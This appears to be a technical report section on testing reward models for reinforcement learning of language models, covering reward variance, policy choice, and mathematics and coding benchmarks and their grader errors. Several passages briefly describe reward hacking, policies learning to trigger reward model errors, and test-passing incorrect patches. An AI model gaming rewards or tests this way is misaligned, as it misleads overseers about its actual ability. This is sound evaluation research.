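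Training also depends on the spacing of the scores. Suppose only the first of four answers is correct. One reward model scores them 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and another scores them 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0. Both give the correct answer the highest score, so they get the same best-of-4 result. Under RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the mean of the others, the first set of scores gives advantages of 2.9, −0.83, −0.97 and −1.1, and training reinforces only the correct answer. The second set gives 1.1, 0.97, 0.83 and −2.9, so training reinforces two wrong answers almost as strongly as the correct one. The advantages would have the same signs under GRPO.

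As an extreme case, Razin and colleagues compressed the gold reward's scores without changing any ranking, so that the answers the policy was likely to write received nearly equal scores (in their terms, the reward had low variance). A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers.

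Selection also ignores how the reward model orders the answers below the top one, whereas training uses the full ranking. *Aletheia* (2026) measures how accurately reward models for code choose the best answer and how closely their full rankings match the true ones. The two measures usually favour the same training methods, but doubling the training budget of one 7-billion-parameter model made it 5.5 points better at choosing on held-out problems and slightly worse at ranking.

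Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n can make any given answer at most n times as likely as before. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that the reward model badly overrates. At n = 256, the trick will appear in at most 2.6% of the chosen answers, too few to have much effect on the curve. A training run that samples 256,000 answers early on will produce the trick about 26 times if its frequency stays the same, and each occurrence makes it more common. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last and can move the policy much further away. An excellent best-of-n curve is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model will behave late in training.

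Malik and colleagues started PPO training from the same policy that had generated the best-of-16 answers, so each of their 17 reward models has both a best-of-16 result and a PPO result.

| Reward models | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3 models, with training prompts similar to those used in PPO | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu 3 and made bad on purpose | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
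| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3, with different training prompts | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

(The columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The starting policy scores 54.1 on the PPO tasks.)

Best-of-16 and PPO results correlate at 0.85 across all 17 reward models, but at −0.54 without the three deliberately bad ones. The reward model with the highest best-of-16 score, 56.4, barely changed the policy's performance when used for training. Among the nine in the top row, the correlation is close to zero, partly because their PPO results are so similar. One of the three bad reward models also beat a good one at best-of-16 (49.8 against 48.0), so the test does not reliably screen out bad ones. These scores are averages over many kinds of task, so the pattern could differ for mathematics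 and code alone. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports both selection and training results for a coding reward model.

Best-of-n can also understate how well a checker works as a training reward. Hou used the same faulty checkers to train the same small model. Training with the accurate checker raised its GSM8K accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, which is 91% and 106% of that gain, whereas selection had kept only 57%. Random errors harm selection more because it relies on a single choice. On a problem where one answer in 32 is right, the faulty checker also approves about three wrong ones, and a random pick among the approved answers is right only about 27% of the time. In training, a correct answer still receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the errors largely cancel over thousands of answers.

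Hou's experiment has only one run with the accurate checker, so the percentages are rough. The errors in the experiment were also random by design, whereas a learned reward model's errors may share a feature that the policy can learn. A developer can look for shared features by reading the wrong answers that a reward model picks at large n. If those answers have little in common, a mediocre curve is not a good reason to reject the reward model.

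## Choosing the policy to train

Most tests of a reward model train a single starting policy, because each extra policy adds another full set of runs. The choice of policy can decide the result. Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward. internlm2-1_8b-reward improved OLMo-2-1B-SFT more than any other reward model did, so a developer who tested only that policy would have picked it. But it improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the least of the 13, and it left Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B-Base far worse than they had started.

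### Seventeen reward models and one policy

In the 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, nine reward models built on Tulu 3 models raised the average score of the starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, from 54.1 to about 60. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers.) Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained with the preference data that most of the reward models used, scores about the same, at 60.3.

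The RewardBench 2 scores of these nine reward models ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Above a fairly low threshold, a better benchmark score made no visible difference to the trained policy. The policy, the prompts or the PPO settings may have capped the result. Whatever the cause, experiments with this policy could be used to identify bad reward models, but not to distinguish decent ones from excellent ones.

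Five other reward models scored between 65.8 and 72.6 on RewardBench 2 but still produced worse policies. The table below compares policy averages for reward models trained at the same learning rate for one pass through their data. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for two reward models with the same settings.

| Preference data for the reward model | Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT | Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
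|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5, 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | no run |

Building the reward model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered the policy's score by three to six points, which is most of the possible gain from training. Using only the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs, lowered it by one or two. The Llama-based reward models still did worse when Malik and colleagues repeated their runs with a weaker KL penalty.

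The researchers conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. They count Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as different lineages, even though both are fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that reward models slightly favour the writing of the model they were built on. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might therefore train a Tulu policy to write more like that model instead of giving better answers, though no experiment has tested this explanation.

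With only one policy, the experiment can't distinguish a reward model that is mismatched to that policy from one that would be poor for any policy. A proper test would also train a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model. Shang and colleagues' results come close to such a test and give the lineage explanation little support. Their 13 reward models include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was the second-worst choice for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and tied for third-worst for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was built on a Llama model. The comparison is loose because these runs used general chat prompts and a gold reward, but it suggests that shared lineage is an unreliable guide to choosing a reward model.

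Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The advice is sensible under either explanation. In the table, the recipe that combined both datasets worked well on the Tulu model but badly on the Llama model.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

A reward model may also suit one policy better than another because of how far apart it scores each policy's answers. Razin and colleagues call this the reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because if a policy's answers are all alike, almost any reward model will give them similar scores.

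Suppose a policy solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, makes a small slip 30% of the time and goes badly wrong 60% of the time. Reward models A and B rank the three kinds of answer identically but space them differently. In a simplified policy that has one adjustable number for each kind of answer y, training changes that number in proportion to

π(y) × [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward.

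| Answer | Probability | Score from A | Push from A | Score from B | Push from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 1 | +0.075 | 0.52 | +0.0015 |
| Small slip | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.075 | 0.51 | +0.0015 |
| Badly wrong | 0.6 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.50 | −0.003 |

Both reward models have perfect ranking accuracy, but every training signal from B is 50 times weaker than the one from A. The reward variance is 0.1125 with A and 0.000045 with B.

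Razin and colleagues prove that low variance also slows real language models, which turn their internal numbers into probabilities in a similar way. The time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, including the gold reward, is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. In the example the variance is 2,500 times smaller with B, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also gives only a minimum. High variance does not guarantee fast progress, or progress in the right direction.

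GRPO removes much of B's disadvantage because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. For a group with one correct answer, one with a small slip and two that fail badly, the advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90 with either reward model. RLOO keeps the 50-fold difference, and so does Dr. GRPO, a variant that, according to Gupta and Joshi, omits the division.

GRPO's division magnifies noise in the scores as well as the differences that matter. If B's scores also vary by 0.01 for irrelevant reasons such as wording, the noise is as large as those differences. Multiplying all of B's scores by 50 would have the same drawback. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling rewards did not change the pattern of their results.

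Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. The one trained only on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.630, compared with 0.314 for the one trained only on other models' answers. The sixth was the compressed gold reward from the previous section, with a variance of 0.111. Across all six, the policy's gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

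The compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, contributed a lot to the negative correlation for accuracy. The correlation for variance fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 in four variations of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone in the original experiment and all four variations, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94.

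The compressed reward might also have done much better under GRPO. Razin and colleagues made it by shrinking the gold reward's scores a thousandfold on half of the training prompts. They then normalised each reward model's scores with a single mean and standard deviation for all prompts, which cannot undo shrinking that affects only some of them. GRPO normalises the scores within each prompt's group of responses, so it would undo most of the shrinking. The warning that accurate reward models can train a policy slowly therefore applies mainly to algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

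### The best reward model changes with the policy

Razin and colleagues also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy being trained. Their proof uses two reward models that each give a high score to just one good answer. In mathematics, one might reward only an algebraic solution and the other only a geometric one. The second would give the same score to everything written by a policy that never attempts geometry, so the policy would learn nothing. GRPO would not help, because every advantage would be zero.

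To check this in practice, they trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the smaller policies' gain in gold reward, averaged over three RLOO runs.

| Policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.108 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.105 |

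RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best choice for Llama-3.2-1B SFT and the worst for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although both policies come from the same pretrained model. The Instruct version had already received much more training. Its answers had lower reward variance under all four reward models (0.26 to 0.34, against 0.50 to 0.64 for the SFT version), and it gained less from each of them. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with every policy, and training with it raised the proxy reward the most, but it was also the least accurate, and the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly.

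The best reward model also changed with the policy under GRPO. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the worst of the four for Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.067, and the best for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 0.159. The size of the gaps between rewards explains little of this, because the paper's settings specify two sampled answers per prompt, and with two answers GRPO turns any gap into advantages of +1 and −1. Accuracy doesn't explain it either. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B each ranked 70% of Pythia's own answer pairs correctly, yet Pythia gained about twice as much with GRM-Gemma-2-2B (0.131), perhaps because the two reward models made different mistakes.

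### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on training. Whether an error harms training depends on how often the policy writes the misscored answer and on the scores of the policy's other answers.

| Effect | Error | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores above the best one | The policy can move towards the bad answer (reward hacking) |
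| Harmful | A bad answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score | The policy can stall on it |
| Benign | An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Training generally still makes the answer less likely |
| Benign | An answer that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | The error barely affects the updates |
| Beneficial | A mediocre answer that the policy often writes gets a low score | The policy can reach the best answer sooner |

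One of the paper's simulations shows how an error can help. It uses a policy with five possible answers. The best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 5%. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad answers each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15%.

With these rewards, the policy's average reward is 0. By the formula for a simplified policy, the push on the best answer is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre answer gains so quickly that the best answer's probability falls at first, even though the rewards contain no errors. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, its average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer's reward is then only 0.2 above the average, and the policy very rarely writes that answer, so it receives almost no push.

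If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy's average reward starts at −0.9. The push on the best answer is now 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the push on the mediocre answer is −0.05, so the policy goes straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The proof assumes that the answers have nothing in common, so that making one more likely does not directly make another more likely. According to the paper, the stall need not happen when the mediocre answer resembles the best one. In mathematics, a solution with one arithmetic slip shares most of its steps with a correct solution, so giving it a fairly high score may do little harm. A program that handles only the easy inputs may have much less in common with a correct one.

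The researchers also tested partial credit on a real language model, training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, in the same response. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the policy began much better at one constraint than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. But in about half of the runs in this setting, the policy learned neither constraint from the all-or-nothing reward because it had too rarely satisfied both by chance. When the policy began about equally good at both, either reward tended to work. The same choice arises in coding, where a reward can count the share of tests passed or require all of them to pass.

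The result about rare answers also has a limit, since its guarantee holds only if the answer is exponentially rarer for longer training runs. During a long training run, a policy can therefore still learn to trigger reward model errors, even if the starting policy almost never triggers them.

### Adjusting ranking accuracy for the policy

Shang and colleagues used these categories to adjust ranking accuracy. Each example has a prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and one or more worse answers y⁻. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of examples for which

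max r(x, y⁻) < max{ r(x, y⁺), V̄(x) }

where max r(x, y⁻) is the highest score of any worse answer, and V̄(x) is the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to x. The researchers estimated this average from 10 sampled answers.

For example, suppose the reward model gives the better answer 1.2 and the worse one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not count it if the policy's own answers average 2.0, because training would make both answers less likely anyway. It does count the error if they average 1.0, because training would then favour the worse answer.

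The test of this measure used three RLOO runs for each of the 52 combinations of the 13 reward models and four policies. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains was always below 0.4 and was negative for one policy.

In the published results, the improvement varied by policy. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the rank correlation rises from about −0.1 with ordinary accuracy to just under 0.4 with the harm-aware version. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, it barely changes, from −0.21 to −0.18. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it stays at about 0.34 because the two measures are nearly identical for that policy. They are probably so similar because this model has had no fine-tuning and its own answers score poorly, so few stored answers fall below its average.

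Neither accuracy on the training pairs nor harm-aware accuracy predicted that internlm2-1_8b-reward would ruin two policies. It ranked 82.8% of the training pairs correctly, sixth of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy for those two policies was also unremarkable (85.0% and 83.2%). Accuracy on RewardBench 2, whose prompts differ from the training prompts, was even less informative and correlated negatively with the gains.

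These experiments measured chat quality with a gold reward, so the correlations could differ for mathematics or code with checked answers. The choice of judge also affects the rankings. When a GPT model compared the trained policies' answers with those of the starting policies, internlm2-1_8b-reward came fourth for OLMo instead of first.

### Rules for choosing a policy

The safest choice is to train the policy the developer intends to deploy, starting from the same checkpoint. If that is too expensive, the next best choice is a smaller model from the same family with similar fine-tuning. In the results from Shang and colleagues, the rankings of the 13 reward models for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct have a rank correlation of 0.78. The ranking for the 3B model has a correlation of 0.57 with the ranking for the Qwen policy and only 0.13 with the ranking for OLMo.

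Results from a smaller model in the same family can still be misleading. After the 1B Llama model was trained with internlm2-1_8b-reward, the GPT judge preferred it to the starting policy less than 1% of the time. For the 3B model, the figure was 70%. A collapse in the small model is therefore a reason to repeat the test on the larger one before rejecting the reward model.

To claim that a reward model is good in general, researchers need to train policies from at least two model families. Few vary the family much. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Qwen models can respond to a faulty reward quite differently from other models. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed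 when they flipped 30%. Evidence also suggests that some Qwen models saw popular mathematics benchmarks before this training began, which is another reason to include a different family. Researchers should report the results for each policy separately, since an average could hide that the reward model helped one policy and ruined another.

Finally, the policy has to solve some of the training problems, but not nearly all of them. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains both correct and incorrect ones with probability

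1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, a group of eight sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones 8% of the time when p is 0.01, 57% when p is 0.1, 99% when p is 0.5 and 34% when p is 0.95. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, a learned reward model still changes the policy, but those updates don't depend on whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what the test is meant to measure. Before the first training run, a developer can estimate the share of mixed groups by sampling a few dozen answers to each of several hundred training problems. If the share is low, the developer can change the problems or use larger groups, and keep the policy that matters for deployment.

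## Choosing mathematics and coding benchmarks

The chosen policy's starting score on a benchmark should be neither very low nor very high. If training with a good reward model removes a tenth of a policy's errors, a policy that starts at 50% on a 500-problem test will solve 25 more problems. One that starts at 95% will solve only two or three more, which is easy to mistake for luck. A policy that starts near zero can get much closer to solving the problems without its score changing.

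The benchmark also needs enough problems to keep sampling error small, and none of them should appear among the training prompts. Overlap is easy to miss with the MATH dataset, which originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. OpenAI later moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training data for a process reward model and kept the other 500, now known as MATH-500, for testing. A developer who trains on the enlarged set and tests on all 5,000 is testing mostly on training problems. In a best-of-n test, overlap with the reward model's own training data matters just as much, because the reward model scores answers to the test problems directly.

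The grader should also be independent of the reward used in any control run. If the same rule-based checker provides the control run's reward and marks the benchmark, the control policy was trained to satisfy that checker, while the policies trained with reward models were not.

### Mathematics problems and short programs

| Benchmark | Problems | What the grader checks | Best models | Policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters |
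|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Final number of a school word problem | Above 95% | Suits the smallest; near the ceiling for many larger ones |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Final answer to a competition problem | Above 95% | Suits most |
| AIME 2024, 2025, 2026 | 30 a year | A whole number from 0 to 999 | Near 100% | Too hard for many |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | Short Python function, against tests | Rarely reported | Some room left |
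| MBPP+ | 378 | Short Python function, against tests | Rarely reported | Some room left |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | Contest program, against hidden tests | Above 80% | Plenty of room |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Change to a real Python project, against hidden tests | 95.5% | Too hard for most |

The best models passed 95% on GSM8K and MATH-500 by early 2025, so neither test can rank them any more, though both can still rank small policies. GSM8K suits Hou's 1-billion-parameter policy, for example, which solved fewer than half of the problems even after training. Many instruction-tuned policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters already start at 80% or 90% on GSM8K, so MATH-500 is the better choice for them.

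Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points of a year's score, so one lucky answer can change the score by more than the difference between two reward models. Sampling many answers per problem reduces this effect, but the score still depends on only 30 problems. The newest year is preferable mainly because the policy is less likely to have seen its problems in training. LiveCodeBench dates its problems so that evaluators can select ones newer than the policy's training data, but version 6 ends in April 2025, so it has no such problems for a policy trained on later data.

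Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, provide a check on whether the coding benchmarks still separate small policies. They trained four policies with each of five automatic rewards: correct answer format, valid syntax, passing static checks (which analyse a program without running it), similarity to a reference program, and passing tests. These rewards differ far more than two good reward models would. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst rewards on each benchmark.

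| Policy | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| DiffuCoder-7B | 18.9 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Dream-Coder-7B | 9.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The benchmarks separate the rewards much better for the last two policies, which are diffusion models (they refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right). For Seed-Coder, the gap on HumanEval+ is four problems. Seed-Coder starts at 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, so it has plenty of room to improve, yet the five rewards leave it within a point of the same score. To separate the rewards, a benchmark must therefore leave the policy room to improve, and it must also measure something the policy can learn from the training.

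For three of the four policies, a different reward scored highest on each of the three benchmarks. Some of this disagreement is noise, since each score comes from one training run and one answer per problem. A developer who used only one benchmark would still have seen a clear winner, but that result would probably have been unreliable.

### Tests on real software

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and its change must pass all of them. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened the problems for unfair tests. It withdrew its support in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

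OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. OpenAI also found that leading models could recite some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, a sign of contamination. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, for now.

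About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could pass them from the description alone, the highest possible score without guesswork or memorisation would be about 84%. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. It may be very good at guessing what the tests require, or it may remember the projects. Either way, the last few points are a poor measure of programming skill. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

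Mythos 5 solved 80.3% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, has gone through several versions as models improved. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models, and the top score was 92.8% on version 2.1 and 57.9% on version 4.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, also publishes *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that requires more than passing tests. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks based on their own code, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading criteria cover whether a change works, fits the project's conventions and includes useful tests, and whether it fixes the same bug in places that the request didn't mention. A solution that fails any of the blocking criteria scores zero. At the benchmark's release in October 2026, eight models scored from 17.7% (Kimi K3) to 45.5% (Claude Opus 5.5).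 The same models had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version.

FrontierCode 2.0 ranks frontier models well, but it would be a poor choice for a small policy. A policy with 8 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, would probably score close to zero, and the blocking criteria would hide most of its partial progress.

### Errors in the grader

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four mathematics checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. The two lowest figures come from the same library, Math-Verify, set once to read plain expressions and once to read LaTeX (a markup language for formulas). The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

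Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting, partly because half of the rewrites for that checker changed only whitespace or punctuation. Rewrites of sets failed about as often (37.5%, against 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation), but there were far fewer of them. Real policies don't produce these variants in the same proportions as the test, so a checker that accepts 80% of the rewrites doesn't necessarily lower a policy's score by a fifth.

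The effect on real scores can still be large. According to Gupta and Joshi, the answer extraction method alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. By comparison, the nine good reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Tulu 3 produced policies whose averages differed by only 1.2.

Checker errors can also exaggerate the gain from training. Suppose a policy solves 60% of the problems but ends a third of its final answers with a full stop that the checker can't handle, so it scores 40%. If training only removes the full stops, the score rises to 60%, which looks like a big improvement in mathematics. Something similar may explain why Qwen2.5-7B started at only 4.8% on MATH-500 in the study with flipped rewards that Gupta and Joshi survey. Qwen's developers had reported about 50% on MATH for the same model with worked examples in the prompt, so much of its gain from training probably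 came from following the answer format.

Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One of the four that Xin tested allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct number was 10,000 or more. This can't affect AIME, where answers stop at 999, but MATH and GSM8K both contain larger ones.

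The usual weakness of coding benchmarks is too few tests. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests, which lowered pass@k by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. The expansion also revealed errors in 11% of the original reference solutions. Extra tests can reverse a conclusion about a reward by catching bugs that the original tests missed. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder to write valid syntax, its score rose from 88.4% to 89.6% on HumanEval but fell from 84.1% to 81.7% on HumanEval+.

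Adding tests to a coding benchmark can catch more wrong programs, but it can also reject correct ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original MBPP tests but failed an extended set, and inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong. The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject some correct changes, and they can accept incorrect ones. When an automated attacker searched for changes that would pass despite being known to be incorrect, it found one on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

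Developers can find many of these errors with little effort by saving every answer, grading it with two different checkers, and reading the cases where the checkers disagree. They should do this for the starting policy as well as the trained ones, because a checker that misses correct answers only from the starting policy makes every gain look larger than it is.

### Right answers reached by invalid methods

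Comparing final answers, even perfectly, can credit a policy with reasoning it didn't do. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that reach the reference answer by guessing, partial enumeration or numerical search when the problem calls for a derivation. They found these shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct used such shortcuts.

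What counts as invalid is partly a matter of judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size from the number's sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But the multiplication proves the answer correct, and many mathematicians would accept it. A guess that fits the conditions but comes with no argument against other candidates is much more worrying.

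The rates are also uncertain. A panel of language models labelled the solutions, and the researchers call its figures lower bounds because it found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified in 300 solutions. But the same results imply that the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions the panel flagged. These errors nearly cancelled on the 300 solutions, where the panel flagged 32.4% and the experts flagged 35.2%. On easier problems, where shortcuts are rare, the panel could just as well overcount.

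The finding is still relevant to the choice between GSM8K and AIME. Ren and colleagues report that shortcuts are more common when a problem has a short answer that is easy to verify and when the model is too weak to solve it properly. A small policy on AIME meets both conditions. Two reward models could then produce policies with equal AIME scores, even if one policy had improved at deriving answers and the other at guessing them.

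Instructing a policy to avoid shortcuts and to abstain when it has no valid derivation can expose part of the difference between how often its answers are correct and how often they are also properly derived. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest version of this instruction reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. Small policies may not follow such an instruction reliably, so for them it is safer to read a few dozen correct solutions from each trained policy without knowing which reward model was used to train it.

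### Tasks unlike the training tasks

A policy can improve on a benchmark by learning the conventions of a task format, such as how much working to show or when to stop. If the benchmark has the same format as the training tasks, a higher score could reflect either these conventions or a more general skill. Testing the policy on different tasks helps to separate the two, and also shows whether training has damaged other abilities.

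In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested how far training gains carry over to other benchmarks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 changes to real software projects and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks passed, or zero if the change broke something that had worked before. They then evaluated the model on six benchmarks, some with a different harness (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files).

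| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Difference from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Same format, new harness |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features to build |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, internet access |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 |
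| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Builds lasting hours, new harness |

The smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the two benchmarks closest to the training tasks. That benchmark alone would have greatly understated the benefit of training. The pooled improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but several of the individual results are less reliable. On SWE-Marathon, the trained model solved five tasks, up from one. Its Terminal-Bench 3 score excludes eight runs that failed for technical reasons; counting them as failures would make the score 10.8%. The starting model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from a public leaderboard and may differ from what the researchers would have measured. On DeepSWE, they ran the starting model themselves and got 26.5%, compared with the public figure of 31.0%.

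All three researchers work at Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. Their experiment shows that gains from reinforcement learning on code can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Because it has only one training run and no learned reward model, it doesn't show whether some rewards produce gains that carry over better than others. Researchers comparing reward models can test this by running the same distant benchmarks on every trained policy.

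Transfer also makes a good score harder to interpret. In earlier work by the same group, training on office tasks with no software engineering raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. A policy may therefore do better on a coding benchmark because it has learned to read instructions carefully and check its work. This improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the reward model scores good code higher than bad code.

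Pass rates can also hide how close a policy came to solving a task. When the starting model failed a DeepSWE task, its typical attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Recording the share of tests passed alongside pass@1 takes no extra work and can show progress on tasks that are still too hard for the policy to solve.

### An example set for an 8-billion-parameter policy

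A developer comparing learned reward models by training an instruction-tuned policy with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems could reasonably use the following set of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Main result | The policy probably starts in the middle of the range, and the problems resemble those in training |
| GSM8K | Check for damage | The policy has little room to improve, so a clear fall is more informative than a small rise |
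| AIME 2025 and 2026 | Harder mathematics | The problems are more difficult than most training problems, but there are only 60, so each needs many sampled answers |
| HumanEval+ and MBPP+ | Transfer to code | They are cheap to run, use extended tests and together have 542 problems |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Transfer to harder code | It has many problems and leaves plenty of room for improvement |

For a 1-billion-parameter policy, GSM8K should be the main result, and AIME can be left out because the policy would solve almost none of it. If the policy is trained on programming problems, LiveCodeBench should be the main result, with MATH-500 used to test transfer to mathematics. SWE-bench Pro and the newer agentic tests are worth adding only if the policy can already use a harness and solve some of the tasks.

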